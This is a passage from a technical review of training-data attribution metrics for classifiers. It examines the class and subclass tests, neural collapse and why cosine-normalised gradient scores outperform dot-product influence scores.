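| Grad-Cos | .99 | .99 | .99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .97 |

Grad-Dot averages about .90 for the six logistic regressions but only .53 for the seven neural networks. The influence function's average also drops, from .53 to .21. Relative influence does well everywhere except on CIFAR10, where it is barely better than chance. The average for the last-layer cosine covers only the neural networks, because a logistic regression has no hidden layer.

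On MNIST and CIFAR10, the influence function does no better than a random choice. A metric that returned the same training image for every input would also score about .10, and the influence function nearly does this, because a few examples with very large gradients outscore the rest. It returned the same story, about the death of a Greek judoka and labelled "sports", for both the IBM headline and a headline about John Kerry's lead in a Californian opinion poll.

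The cosine similarity of raw pixels reaches a success rate of .94 on MNIST without using the model. Metrics on raw inputs and hidden layers ignore the labels, so their success rate is how often the nearest training example has the label that the model predicts. Handwritten digits with similar pixels are usually the same digit, and the CNN is right 98% of the time, so the label and the prediction nearly always agree. A high success rate on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a metric reflects the model. CIFAR10 is more informative, since the pixel metric reaches only .29 there.

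The most striking result is for a logistic regression on CIFAR10 that classified only 35% of the images correctly. Grad-Cos had a success rate of 1.00, so for about two images in three, it supported a wrong label with a training example from that class. If the researchers had compared the examples' classes with the true labels of the test images, the success rate would have been .35, the model's accuracy. A perfect score on this test is therefore no reason to trust the predictions, though the examples might help users notice mistakes, for instance when they see a ship offered as the explanation for a frog.

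### Ten examples instead of one

A user may want to see several examples, and Hanawa and colleagues expect several matching examples to inspire more confidence than one would, so the top-*k* version of the test requires all of the first *k* examples to have the predicted label. With ten classes and *k* = 10, a random choice would succeed about once in ten billion attempts.

Grad-Cos had a top-10 success rate of .92 on CIFAR10 with both the CNN and MobileNetV2. The last-layer cosine reached .98 with MobileNetV2 but only .33 with the CNN. Grad-Dot scored .15 with the CNN and .00 with MobileNetV2. The influence function scored .00 for every image model on which it ran.

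Some decline is inevitable because one wrong label among the ten examples fails the test. If each of the ten matched independently at the rate for the top example, Grad-Cos would score .99¹⁰, or about .90, which is close to the actual figure. The last-layer cosine with the CNN would score .78¹⁰, or about .08. Its actual rate of .33 is four times as high, so its failures must cluster. Some photographs have ten neighbours with the predicted label, while others lie where the network mixes up the classes. A user can't tell from a single example which kind of photograph they have.

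The stricter version also separates metrics that looked similar before. On Vehicle, the last-layer cosine drops from .74 to .22, while Grad-Cos drops only from 1.00 to .95.

### Later results on larger models

Hanawa and colleagues calculated the influence function only for models with at most 31,000 parameters, so its poor results may not carry over to larger ones. In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) repeated the class test with a small convolutional network on MNIST and with ResNet-18, a much larger network, on CIFAR10. To save time, they calculated the influence function from the last layer's parameters only. Its success rate was .107 on MNIST, again no better than chance, but .835 on CIFAR10. They suspect that the rates differ because the MNIST network has far fewer parameters in its last layer. The influence function can therefore usually find an example of the right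 class under some conditions, and its poor results on small networks don't hold in general.

DualView, the method that the paper proposes, scored .979 on MNIST and .868 on CIFAR10. These scores are odd because they are exactly the same as those of gradient similarity, and because DualView should have passed practically every time. It retrains the network's last layer as a support vector machine and divides the output among the training examples. By its formula, only examples with the label being explained can count in favour of that label, provided that the last hidden layer contains no negative values, as is normal in networks of this type.

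A likely explanation is that the experiments compared the examples with the true labels, even though Yolcu and colleagues define the test by the model's predicted label. Any method that always returns an example of the predicted class would then score the same as the model's accuracy, so all such methods would tie. If so, the influence function's .835 on CIFAR10 is close to the highest possible score.

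*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) extends the test to the fine-tuning of language models. These models generate text instead of choosing among fixed classes, so the paper labels examples by type of task, by source data set or, for a collection called SafeRLHF, by whether they are safe or harmful. It compares its own method, AirRep, which learns a representation of texts for attribution, with LoGra, which uses gradients, and GTE-Small, a general-purpose text-embedding model. AirRep was the best at identifying the source within Tulu, a mixture of instruction data. On SafeRLHF it beat LoGra but did worse than GTE-Small, a result the paper attributes to the lack of harmful content in AirRep's training data.

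GTE-Small succeeds much as raw pixels do on MNIST. This off-the-shelf embedding model contains no information about the fine-tuned model, but texts about harmful subjects resemble one another. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* also gives a different reason for the requirement, which is that harmful training data is expected to make harmful output more likely. This is a causal claim, and matching labels can't establish it.

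### Passing without explaining anything

Random scores with a large bonus for training examples that have the predicted label would have a success rate of 1.00, slightly better than Grad-Cos. Developers could get the same result with any metric by searching only those examples. Even the influence function would then pass, although the examples selected with it from within the class might be no better than before.

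Grad-Cos contains something like this bonus. For a logistic regression, its score is the cosine of the two inputs multiplied by the cosine of the two residuals, where a residual is the list of predicted probabilities minus the list that gives the label probability 1. The residual cosine can be negative only when the two examples have different labels. Hanawa and colleagues found the same tendency in the CNN on CIFAR10. They also found that the residual cosine alone was no better than chance at picking out the right subclass.

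Comparing the .996 of Grad-Cos directly with the .888 of the last-layer cosine is misleading, because the formula for Grad-Cos includes the labels, which largely guarantees a high score. The last-layer cosine doesn't use the labels and could easily have failed, so its lower score is more informative.

A single minimal requirement doesn't have to exclude every bad metric. But random scores with a bonus also pass the randomization test, so only the subclass test is left to exclude them.

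### When the most influential example has another label

Many researchers judge attribution by the effect of removing examples. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), a natural "ground truth" is the change in test loss after removing some examples and retraining the model in the same way. Labels play no special role in this definition, and the example with the largest effect may well belong to another class.

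Suppose the training set consists of ten cats on sofas, ten dogs on grass and one dog on a sofa. A linear classifier has two weights, one for the face input (1 for a cat, −1 for a dog) and one for the sofa input (1 if present, otherwise 0). The targets are 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and training minimises the sum of squared errors plus ten times the sum of squared weights. A new cat on grass gets a score of 0.632 in favour of "cat". The following table shows the score after removing one example and retraining.

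| Removed example | Score for "cat" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.632 |
| One cat on a sofa | 0.627 |
| One dog on grass | 0.617 |
| The dog on a sofa | 0.600 |

The dog on the sofa supports the label "cat" more than any of the ten cats does. It is the only example showing that an animal on a sofa need not be a cat, so it makes the classifier rely more on the face. Each cat matters little because the other nine provide the same information. Removing all ten lowers the score to 0.522, a drop more than twice the sum of the drops from removing each one separately. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* points out that methods that add up individual scores miss such interactions.

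A metric that correctly identified the dog on the sofa as influential would fail the class test. Hanawa and colleagues can reply that their requirements apply only to similarity-based explanations. This answers most of the objection, since the dog is a poor precedent for a cat. On that reading, the influence function's score of .09 on MNIST is a reason not to present its top example as a precedent, but we can infer little from it about how well the function estimates the effect of removing a training example.

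The class test only concerns the example with the highest score, so it also allows examples that count against a prediction. Yolcu and colleagues, for instance, show users two rows of training images for each prediction, one with evidence for the chosen label and one with evidence against it. Allowing the second row doesn't resolve the case of the dog on the sofa, which belongs in the first.

But even if the class test is applied only to similarity scores, it can reject a correct choice, because similar examples can have different labels. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also separates similarity from influence, and states that its form of attribution "does not seek causation". It requires the similarity scores to reflect the model's own representation. If a network's hidden layers place a photo of a cat closest to a photo of a dog, the dog photo is the correct choice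 by this standard.

An example that fails the class test can even be useful. In one case from AGNews, the network classified a sports headline as "science and technology". Both ℓ2 metrics on hidden layers returned a story labelled "sports", about a baseball team stuck in Florida before a game. The metrics failed the test, but the story would have given a reader good reason to doubt the prediction, and an example chosen to match the predicted label would have hidden that reason.

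### Labels and what the user sees

The test checks the label of the chosen example, but the user looks at its content. If a photo of a dog is mislabelled "cat", a metric can pass the test by returning that photo as the reason for calling another animal a cat. The user then sees the kind of explanation that the requirement is supposed to prevent. A metric that instead returns a photo of a cat mislabelled "dog" fails the test, even if the photo looks like an ideal precedent.

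Limiting the requirement to similarity-based explanations doesn't solve this problem, because both cases involve such explanations. Hanawa and colleagues object to mislabelled examples as evidence, but their class test doesn't exclude such examples. This should have little effect on the success rates for a carefully labelled collection like MNIST, but it could matter a great deal for data with many labelling errors, especially with metrics that favour mislabelled examples. In that case, it would be safer to have people look at a sample of the returned examples and judge which class each one belongs to.

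## Experiments that check a hidden subclass

Two images can share a broad label and have little else in common. Suppose a classifier has learned only the labels "animal" and "vehicle". It labels a photo of a cat "animal", and a relevance metric returns a training photo of a frog to explain the prediction. The frog has the predicted label, so the metric passes the class test, but a user may well wonder why the example isn't a cat.

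Hanawa and colleagues note that classes in real data often contain unlabelled subclasses. Their identical subclass test checks whether a metric returns a training example from the same subclass as the test input, even though the training labels don't identify the subclasses. Their example is a network that sorts handwritten digits into "odd" and "even". If the network labels a 7 "odd", any odd digit passes the class test, but only another 7 passes the subclass test.

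### Hiding ten classes behind two labels

On CIFAR10, the procedure is:

1. Assign each of the ten original classes at random to one of two new classes, A and B. Class A might contain cats, frogs, horses, ships and trucks, and B the other five.
2. Replace every training label with A or B and train the network on the new labels.
3. Draw 500 test images that the network labels correctly.
4. For each of them, find the training example with the highest score and check whether it comes from the same original class.

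If s(z) is the original class of an example, now its subclass, the requirement is

argmax R(z, z′) = z̄ ⟹ s(z̄) = s(z).

For a cat that the network correctly labels "A", only another cat will do.

Hanawa and colleagues merge the classes at random so that the results don't depend on a particular taxonomy. If they had used "animal" and "vehicle", a metric that suited this division would have had an advantage. Random merging can also put cats and ships together in A. They have no obvious common feature that sets them apart from everything in B, so the network has to learn separately that each belongs to A. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) bases the test on this reasoning, that the subclasses within a merged class have no semantic similarity and the most relevant example should therefore come from the input's own subclass.

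But a random merge can still put similar classes together. With five classes on each side, cats and dogs share a label in four of every nine possible splits, and training then does little to make the network distinguish them.

A metric that gives random scores plus a large bonus for the predicted label passes the other two tests but fails this one. A random choice among all the CIFAR10 training images matches the subclass one time in ten. The bonus narrows the choice to images with the right new label, raising the rate to one in five, but the label contains no further information about the subclass. In general, if C equally large classes are merged into two, the bonus raises the rate from 1/C to 2/C, however unevenly the classes are split. For AGNews and Vehicle, which have only four classes, the rate is already .50.

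### Success rates

The average success rates over all datasets and models were .753 for Grad-Cos, .738 for the all-layer cosine, .659 for relative influence, .309 for the influence function and .180 for the Fisher kernel. The table shows the rates for the neural networks. Its first row gives the rate expected from choosing at random among training examples with the right new label, assuming classes of equal size.

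| Metric | MNIST, CNN | CIFAR10, CNN | CIFAR10, MobileNetV2 | TREC, Bi-LSTM | AGNews, Bi-LSTM | Vehicle, MLP | Segment, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, right label | .20 | .20 | .20 | .33 | .50 | .50 | .29 |
| Raw input, cosine | .95 | .31 | .29 | .82 | .49 | .68 | .92 |
| Last layer, cosine | .89 | .33 | .32 | .75 | .54 | .68 | .93 |
| All layers, cosine | .98 | .50 | .71 | .77 | .59 | .67 | .94 |
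| Influence function | .12 | .06 | – | .31 | .25 | .34 | .16 |
| Relative influence | .70 | .15 | – | .72 | .56 | .86 | .62 |
| Fisher kernel | .19 | .11 | – | .30 | .28 | .16 | .16 |
| Grad-Dot | .42 | .24 | .20 | .45 | .50 | .47 | .34 |
| Grad-Cos | .97 | .43 | .54 | .81 | .65 | .82 | .81 |

Grad-Cos has a slightly higher average than the all-layer cosine because its average includes six logistic regressions, while that of the all-layer cosine covers only the neural networks. Over the seven neural networks alone, the all-layer cosine averages .74 and Grad-Cos .72. The all-layer cosine is clearly better on CIFAR10, by .71 to .54 with MobileNetV2 and by .50 to .43 with the CNN, but Grad-Cos is better on both text datasets.

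The logistic regressions also provide little evidence about hidden subclasses. For these models, Grad-Cos is the cosine of the inputs multiplied by the cosine of the residuals. With only two labels, the residual cosine is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't, so Grad-Cos works roughly like the raw-input cosine restricted to examples with the right label. Consistent with this, Grad-Cos has a higher success rate than the raw-input cosine with logistic regression, .39 compared with .31 on CIFAR10 and .72 compared with .53 on AGNews.

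Comparing raw inputs works surprisingly well. Over the twelve cases for which relative influence has a result, the raw-input cosine averages about .70, compared with .659 for relative influence. On TREC it slightly outperforms Grad-Cos even with the neural network. High success rates on MNIST, TREC and Segment are therefore weak evidence that a metric captures anything about the model. CIFAR10 is again the most informative dataset. With MobileNetV2, the all-layer cosine (.71) and Grad-Cos (.54) are both far above raw pixels (.29).

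Hanawa and colleagues also calculated how often all of the first ten examples share the input's subclass. For Grad-Cos, the rate is .86 on MNIST, but on CIFAR10 it is only .06 with MobileNetV2 and .01 with the CNN. For the all-layer cosine, the CIFAR10 rates are .16 and .02. A user who sees ten CIFAR10 training photographs will therefore usually see at least one from another subclass.

A poor metric can also score well on this criterion. On Vehicle, Grad-Dot has a top-ten rate of .39 and Grad-Cos only .16, although Grad-Cos is far better at choosing the top example. Grad-Dot may score higher because a few examples with large gradients, mostly from one subclass, fill its top ten for many inputs. It would then be entirely right for inputs from that subclass and entirely wrong for the rest.

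### A minimum that no metric reliably meets

In the randomization test, Hanawa and colleagues counted a metric as failing if it had a high correlation on even one dataset. They set no explicit pass mark for the subclass test, but their full results highlight success rates above .5.

If a metric had to reach .5 on every dataset, Grad-Cos would fail, because on CIFAR10 it scores .43 with the CNN and .39 with logistic regression. The all-layer cosine would barely pass, with .50 on the CNN, but it failed the randomization test. No metric in the comparison would then meet all three requirements.

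The requirement could also apply to single explanations, because its definition is either true or false for a given test input. In that case, 46% of the Grad-Cos explanations for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR10 fail it, and a user who doesn't know the subclasses can't tell which ones.

Hanawa and colleagues use the test to compare metrics, and recommend Grad-Cos because it does well overall. That is a sensible use of the results, but being the best available metric doesn't make it fit to explain predictions. The distinction matters here because a low success rate can mean either that the metric fails to reflect what the network has learned about subclasses, or that the network doesn't distinguish them, which is not a fault of the metric.

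### Whether the network still separates the subclasses

A network that only has to tell A from B may not need separate representations of cats and frogs. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* assumes that it learns to distinguish them. Hanawa and colleagues checked this with UMAP, which maps long lists of activations to two dimensions so that similar items tend to lie close together. They found fairly clear clusters for MNIST and TREC, but only vague ones for CIFAR10. They concluded that the models do capture the subclasses, though perhaps not perfectly.

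These maps are weak evidence because they combine the activations of all hidden layers, and on MNIST even an untrained network might well produce clusters. They would be more convincing if they were shown next to maps of an untrained network or used only the last layer.

The last layer looks worse when judged by success rate. When MobileNetV2 was trained on all ten CIFAR10 labels, the last-layer cosine always found an example of the predicted class. When the model was trained on two labels, the last-layer cosine found the right subclass only 32% of the time, compared with 29% for raw pixels. The all-layer cosine found it 71% of the time, so the earlier layers must contain much of the information about subclasses.

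Hanawa and colleagues don't say which labels they used when they pre-trained their CIFAR10 models on the full training set, which makes these results harder to interpret. If they used the original ten, the network was trained to distinguish the classes that the test later treats as hidden. The high rate of the all-layer cosine might then be left over from pre-training, and would be weak evidence about networks trained only on broad labels. If they used A and B from the start, the result is much stronger evidence that networks learn subclasses without subclass labels.

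### Neural collapse

Later research offers a likely reason why the last layer does so poorly. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, describe a pattern that Papyan and colleagues discovered in 2020 and called *neural collapse*. If training continues after a network has stopped making mistakes on its training data, the last-layer activations of all training examples with the same label converge to a single point. According to *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026), the points for the different labels also end up equally far apart, the weights of the output layer align with them, and the network in effect assigns each input to the nearest point.

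If the collapse were complete, all the cats and frogs labelled "A" would have identical activations in the last layer. A metric that uses only this layer could then do no better than a random choice among examples with the right label, which scores .20 on CIFAR10. The last-layer cosine scores .32 and .33, not far above that. However, the subclass test compares test inputs with training examples, and researchers disagree on whether the collapse extends beyond the training data. Yang and colleagues cite one study that found it only in training examples and another that also found it in test inputs.

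Yang and colleagues investigated whether collapse really destroys the information about subclasses. They merged the ten CIFAR10 classes into five pairs, such as cats with ships and cars with frogs, and trained ResNet-18 on the five labels. The usual measure of collapse is

NC₁ = (1/C) · Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where C is the number of labels, Σ_W describes the spread of the activations within each label, Σ_B describes the spread between the label averages, and † marks a pseudoinverse. This measure fell towards zero as expected. But the small variation that remained was not random. Two cats were still closer to each other on average than a cat and a ship, and each label contained two visible clusters. The clusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the training data.

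To measure how much information was left, they reconstructed the ten classes without using the original labels. They reduced the activations to two dimensions, split each of the five labels into two clusters with a standard algorithm, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups. When they matched the groups to the original classes in the way that gave the best result, the classifier was correct on more than 93% of the CIFAR10 test images, about the same as the same network trained on all ten labels.

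This result supports the premise of the subclass test. Only the order in which a relevance metric ranks the training examples matters, so it isn't a problem that the differences within a label are tiny. In a network like this ResNet-18, even a last-layer metric should usually find the right subclass.

Yang and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on four well-separated clusters of points, two for each label. Under certain conditions on the number of points and dimensions, gradient descent makes the neurons respond more to the centres of the clusters than to the noise in individual points. Two points from the same cluster then have much more similar activations than two points from different clusters with the same label.

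It is unclear why the last-layer cosine did so badly in the earlier experiments. Hanawa and colleagues hid about five classes behind each label instead of two, and the choice of network also differed. Yang and colleagues found the fine structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older image network, and its strength also depended on training settings such as the learning rate. Researchers who use the subclass test should therefore check that each network they study has this structure, for instance by trying to recover the subclasses from its activations.

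Collapse also helps explain the advantage of the all-layer cosine. *Topological Neural Collapse* cites work that found weaker collapse in intermediate layers, so these layers can keep more of the differences between subclasses. The paper also finds that patterns of joint neuron activity become more variable within a class late in training. Some variation within a class therefore remains or even grows while the last layer collapses, though it need not follow the boundaries between subclasses.

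Classes that people have grouped for a reason are harder to separate than classes grouped at random. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 official groups of five. When they used the 20 groups as labels, the network mixed up crabs and lobsters, and it mixed up bicycles and motorcycles but kept both apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When they merged the 100 classes into 20 random groups, the network separated the subclasses much better.

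Merging classes at random therefore makes the test easier than most practical cases, so a metric's success rate on random groups probably overstates how often it would find the right breed of dog for a network trained on the label "dog".

### Whether a frog can explain a cat

Hanawa and colleagues discuss the objection that some users may accept a frog as the reason for labelling a cat "animal", for example because both have eyes. They reply that users group animals differently, so some will find the frog implausible, whereas another cat should be acceptable to everyone. An explanation meant for any user should therefore come from the same subclass as the input being explained.

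This is a good argument for preferring the cat when both are available, but it doesn't determine how specific the match must be. Some users might object to a Siamese cat as the explanation for a tabby, and others to a sleeping tabby as the explanation for a running one. By the same reasoning, the metric would have to return an example of the same breed in the same pose. The experiments use "cat" as the subclass because CIFAR10 has no finer labels.

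The answer also concerns only plausibility. A network trained on "animal" and "vehicle" may rely on eyes, in which case the frog is a faithful explanation. It may even be more informative than a second cat, because it shows how broad the learned rule is. Similarly, if a network barely distinguishes the crabs and lobsters in CIFAR-100, a metric that accurately reflects its activations will often return a lobster for a crab, and the subclass test will count this as a failure.

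The experiments can't settle this dispute, because the random classes A and B don't correspond to any taxonomy a user could have in mind. Someone who accepts frogs as explanations for the prediction "animal" can agree with every success rate in the table and still reject the requirement for natural classes.

### Wrong predictions

Hanawa and colleagues apply the subclass test only to inputs that the network labels correctly, because otherwise it would conflict with the class test. If cats belong to A and the network labels a cat "B", the class test requires an example labelled "B", but the subclass test requires a cat, and no correctly labelled cat has that label. On CIFAR10, this restriction excludes 8% of the test images for MobileNetV2, 16% for the CNN and 29% for the logistic regression.

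Users may most need a good explanation in these cases. If the network labelled the cat "B" because it looked like a dog, the most useful example would be a dog from B. But the original labels don't record what the network confused the cat with, so they can't be used to check whether a metric has found the right example.

Some mistakes stay in the test unnoticed, because a network that takes a cat for a dog still gives the correct label if both belong to A. The CNN classifies 72% of the CIFAR10 images correctly with ten labels and 84% with two. If its mistakes with ten labels were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, merging the classes into two groups of five would remove four-ninths of those mistakes and raise its accuracy to about 84%.

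The CNN trained on two labels is a different network and may not confuse the same images. If it does, about one in seven test images are like the cat that the network mistook for a dog. Even a faithful metric would return a dog for such an image and fail, so its success rate would be only about .85. The same calculation gives about .95 for MobileNetV2, which makes far fewer mistakes. Hidden mistakes can therefore explain only a small part of the gap between Grad-Cos's .54 on that network and a perfect score.

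## What formal analysis says about relevance scores

Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos compare the same two gradients and differ only in that Grad-Cos divides by their lengths. With MobileNetV2 on CIFAR10, Grad-Dot returns an example of the predicted class for only 26% of the test images, compared with 99% for Grad-Cos. The lengths must therefore cause Grad-Dot's lower rate.

### How a long vector wins

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) point out that three of the metrics are dot products ⟨φ(z), φ(z′)⟩ and differ only in the feature vector φ:

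- Grad-Dot uses φ(z) = g(z).
- The influence function uses φ(z) = H^(−1/2) g(z).
- The Fisher kernel uses φ(z) = F^(−1/2) g(z).

Applying the matrix H^(−1/2) twice gives H⁻¹, so the inverse Hessian can be split between the two gradients by multiplying each by H^(−1/2). This only works if the loss curves upwards in every direction.

Let t be the feature vector of the test input, a that of a suitable training example and b that of an unsuitable one. A dot product equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine, so b gets the higher score if

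‖t‖ ‖a‖ cos(t, a) < ‖t‖ ‖b‖ cos(t, b).

The length of t cancels. Since cos(t, a) is at most 1, the inequality must hold whenever

‖a‖ < ‖b‖ cos(t, b).

The direction of a no longer matters. If b is long enough, it scores higher than a even when a points in exactly the same direction as t, and b needs only a small positive cosine with t.

The table shows this for the test vector (1, 0).

| Training vector | Length | Dot product | Cosine | Squared distance |
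|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar example (0.9, 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Outlier (2, 10) | 10.2 | 2 | 0.20 | 101 |

The dot product picks the outlier, while the cosine and the distance pick the similar example.

One such outlier can dominate the explanations for many inputs. If all other training vectors have length 1 and cover every direction, the outlier gets the highest score for any test vector within 84 degrees of it on either side, which is 47% of all directions. Barshan and colleagues show this effect with a linear classifier in two dimensions. A single outlier was the most influential example for every test point in a large region, and one of five other badly fitted examples was the most influential for each remaining test point.

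Gradients can easily differ this much in length. In a two-class logistic regression, the gradient has length √2 · (1 − p) · ‖x‖, where p is the probability of the example's label. If two inputs are equally long, the gradient of a mislabelled one with p = 0.01 is 99 times as long as that of a well-fitted one with p = 0.99. The mislabelled example therefore has the larger dot product if its cosine is only slightly more than 0.01, even if the well-fitted one has a cosine of 1. When Hanawa and colleagues checked the lengths for the CNN on CIFAR10, few vectors were very long, but the three dot-product metrics selected only those.

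### Limiting an example's effect on the whole model

Influence functions give every example the same extra weight, and an outlier with that weight moves the parameters much farther than a typical example does. Relative influence addresses this problem by limiting each example's effect on the whole model.

Barshan and colleagues instead compare examples at the same total movement δ. The weight of example i can then change by at most δ/‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖, and its largest possible effect on the test loss is δ|Iᵢ|/‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖, where Iᵢ is its ordinary influence. Since δ is the same for all examples, it doesn't affect the ranking. With the vectors from the table, H equal to the identity matrix and δ = 1, the outlier's weight can change by at most 0.098 and the similar example's by at most 1.10. Their largest effects on the test loss are then 0.20 and 0.99, which are the two cosines.

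The second version limits the expected squared change in the loss, which in effect limits how far the model's predicted probabilities move overall. Both versions rank examples by the absolute size of the effect, so a training example that strongly counts against the prediction could come first, whereas Hanawa's group kept the sign of the effect.

In the two-dimensional illustration, relative influence shrinks the outlier's region, and 65 other examples, rather than five, share the rest. Barshan and colleagues also collected the five most helpful examples for each of 10,000 CIFAR10 test images. Influence functions returned only 4,869 different training images, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.511. Relative influence returned 26,430 different images, with an average probability of 0.928.

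They then retrained a logistic regression on MNIST without the top-ranked training example for each of 100 test images. Removing the example ranked highest by the influence function moved the parameters by 0.039 on average, and removing the one ranked highest by relative influence moved them about a tenth as far. The constraint should have this effect, so the result confirms that the approximation works, but it isn't separate evidence that the selected examples explain the predictions better.

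### Repairs that work and one that does not

Hanawa and colleagues tried to fix all three dot-product metrics by comparing the same feature vectors by cosine or ℓ2 distance instead. With cosine, the influence function becomes the second version of relative influence, and Grad-Dot becomes Grad-Cos. The table shows how often each version passed the class test.

| Feature vector | Dataset and network | Dot product | ℓ2 | Cosine |
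|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | MNIST, CNN | .09 | .72 | .82 |
| Influence function | CIFAR10, CNN | .10 | .14 | .12 |
| Influence function | TREC, Bi-LSTM | .29 | .98 | .99 |
| Fisher kernel | MNIST, CNN | .10 | .77 | .92 |
| Fisher kernel | CIFAR10, CNN | .20 | .82 | .93 |
| Fisher kernel | TREC, Bi-LSTM | .28 | .99 | 1.00 |
| Plain gradient | MNIST, CNN | .30 | .94 | .99 |
| Plain gradient | CIFAR10, CNN | .71 | .99 | .99 |
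| Plain gradient | TREC, Bi-LSTM | .49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Fisher kernel improves the most. With the cosine, its average success rate rises from 0.23 to 0.96 on the class test and from 0.18 to 0.71 on the subclass test. These rates are not far below those of Grad-Cos. The gap is wider when all ten top examples must have the predicted class. On CIFAR10 with the CNN, they do for 54% of the test images with the repaired Fisher kernel and for 92% with Grad-Cos. The repairs do little harm on the randomization test, where all average correlations stay within 0.18 of zero.

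The ℓ2 repair mostly does slightly worse than the cosine, probably because it also penalises vectors that point in a similar direction to the test vector but are longer. For example, the test vector (0.1, 0) is closer to (−0.1, 0), which points in the opposite direction, than to (0.9, 0.1).

On CIFAR10, neither repair helps the influence function. Its cosine version scores only .12 with the CNN and .13 with logistic regression, while random choice would score .10. The cosine ignores the vectors' length, so the problem must be their direction, which only H^(−1/2) changes.

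For example, suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 along the first parameter and 0.0001 along the second. The gradient is (1, 0.1) for the test input, a cat, (1, −0.1) for a training cat, and (−1, 0.1) for a training dog. The cosine with the test gradient is 0.98 for the training cat and −0.98 for the dog. Multiplying the gradients by H^(−1/2) stretches the second entry a hundredfold, giving (1, 10), (1, −10) and (−1, 10), and the cosine becomes −0.98 for the training cat and 0.98 for the dog. Directions in which the loss is almost flat can therefore determine the ranking, even though they contribute very little to the original gradients.

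There may also have been an error in the calculation. For a logistic regression, the Hessian is identical to the Fisher matrix as Barshan and colleagues define it, averaged over labels according to the model's predicted probabilities, so the two cosine metrics should agree exactly. But with logistic regression on CIFAR10, the influence version scored .13 and the Fisher version .99. Hanawa's group may have calculated the Fisher matrix from the actual training labels, which gives a different matrix, or one of the inversions may have been inaccurate. The model had 31,000 parameters and only 5,000 training images, so small numerical choices could change the scores a lot. The .12 is therefore only weak evidence against the idea behind relative influence, but it is a good reason to test an implementation before using it.

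### Why Grad-Cos finds the right class

A logistic regression with C classes has a weight vector w_c for each class and converts the products ⟨w_c, x⟩ into probabilities p_c. For an example with label y, the derivative of the loss with respect to w_c is (p_c − 1)x if c is the label and p_c x if it isn't. Let r be the list of predicted probabilities minus the list with a 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. Both cases are then r_c x, so the full gradient consists of C copies of the input, each multiplied by one entry of r. For two examples,

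⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩ = Σ r_c r′_c ⟨x, x′⟩ = ⟨r, r′⟩ ⟨x, x′⟩.

The length of each gradient is ‖r‖ ‖x‖, and dividing by both lengths gives

Grad-Cos(z, z′) = cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′).

For example, a classifier with the classes cat, dog and fox might assign a test image labelled "cat" the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so its residual r is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training image labelled "cat" with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has the residual (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), whose cosine with the test residual is 0.98. For a training image labelled "dog" with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the residual is (0.3, −0.4, 0.1) and the cosine is −0.84.

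The residual cosine is always at least ½ for equal labels and at most ½ for different ones. The formula supports this claim, which is stronger than the one Hanawa and colleagues make about the cosine's sign.

If two examples have the same label, let u and u′ be the total probabilities that the model gives to the wrong classes for each. The label's entries contribute uu′ to the dot product of the residuals, and the other entries can't reduce it. The residuals are at most √2 · u and √2 · u′ long, so their cosine is at least uu′/(2uu′) = ½. If the labels differ, only classes other than the two labels can contribute positively, and similar reasoning shows that the cosine can't exceed ½. It reaches ½ if, for example, the model is certain that a cat and a dog are both foxes.

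This holds for any weights. If the inputs contain no negative numbers, as with pixel brightness or word counts, cos(x, x′) can't be negative. A training example with a different label can then outscore one with the right label only if its input is more similar to the test input.

An untrained model shows how little the result depends on learning. Hanawa and colleagues don't work out this case, but it follows from their formula. Set the weights close to zero, so that every class has a probability of 1/C, and keep the label of the test input fixed. Each residual then has the entry 1/C − 1 for its label and 1/C for every other class. The dot product of two residuals is (C − 1)/C for equal labels and −1/C for different labels. As each residual has a squared length of (C − 1)/C, the residual cosine is

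- 1 if the labels are equal,
- −1/(C − 1) if they differ, which is −0.11 for ten classes.

With non-negative inputs, every training example with the test input's label then scores zero or more, and every other example scores zero or less. If the input shares a nonzero pixel with at least one example of the right label, the top-scoring example has that label. A model that has learned nothing therefore passes the class test for every such input. It would pass even if the test labels were random, and within the chosen class it would rank examples by the cosine similarity between their pixels and the input's.

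The calculation also applies to a neural network if its last hidden layer has no negative values and its output weights are close to zero. The gradients for the earlier layers are multiplied by the output weights, so they are nearly zero, and the formula stays the same with the last hidden layer in place of the input. A high success rate for Grad-Cos on the class test should therefore be compared with the rate for an untrained network rather than the rate for a random choice.

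### Six axioms and the formula they lead to

One can also start from the properties a relevance score should have and work out which formulas have them. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) do this in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, partly because testing explanations on real users is expensive while a method is still in development. They consider a model f that outputs a single number, such as a score for "cat". Let S(i → x) be the relevance score of training example xᵢ for the prediction f(x).

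| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Σᵢ S(i → x) = f(x) | The scores of all training examples add up to the prediction. |
| Self-explanation | If S(i → i) = 0, then S(i → x) = 0 for all x | An example that doesn't matter to its own prediction doesn't matter to any other. |
| Symmetric zero | If S(i → i) and S(j → j) are not 0, then S(i → j) = 0 implies S(j → i) = 0 | If one example is irrelevant to another, the reverse is also true. |
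| Symmetric cycle | S(1 → 2) S(2 → 3) S(3 → 1) = S(3 → 2) S(2 → 1) S(1 → 3), and likewise for longer cycles | Multiplying the scores around a closed loop gives the same result in both directions. |
| Continuity | S(i → x′) approaches S(i → x) as x′ approaches x | A tiny change to the input doesn't make the score jump. |
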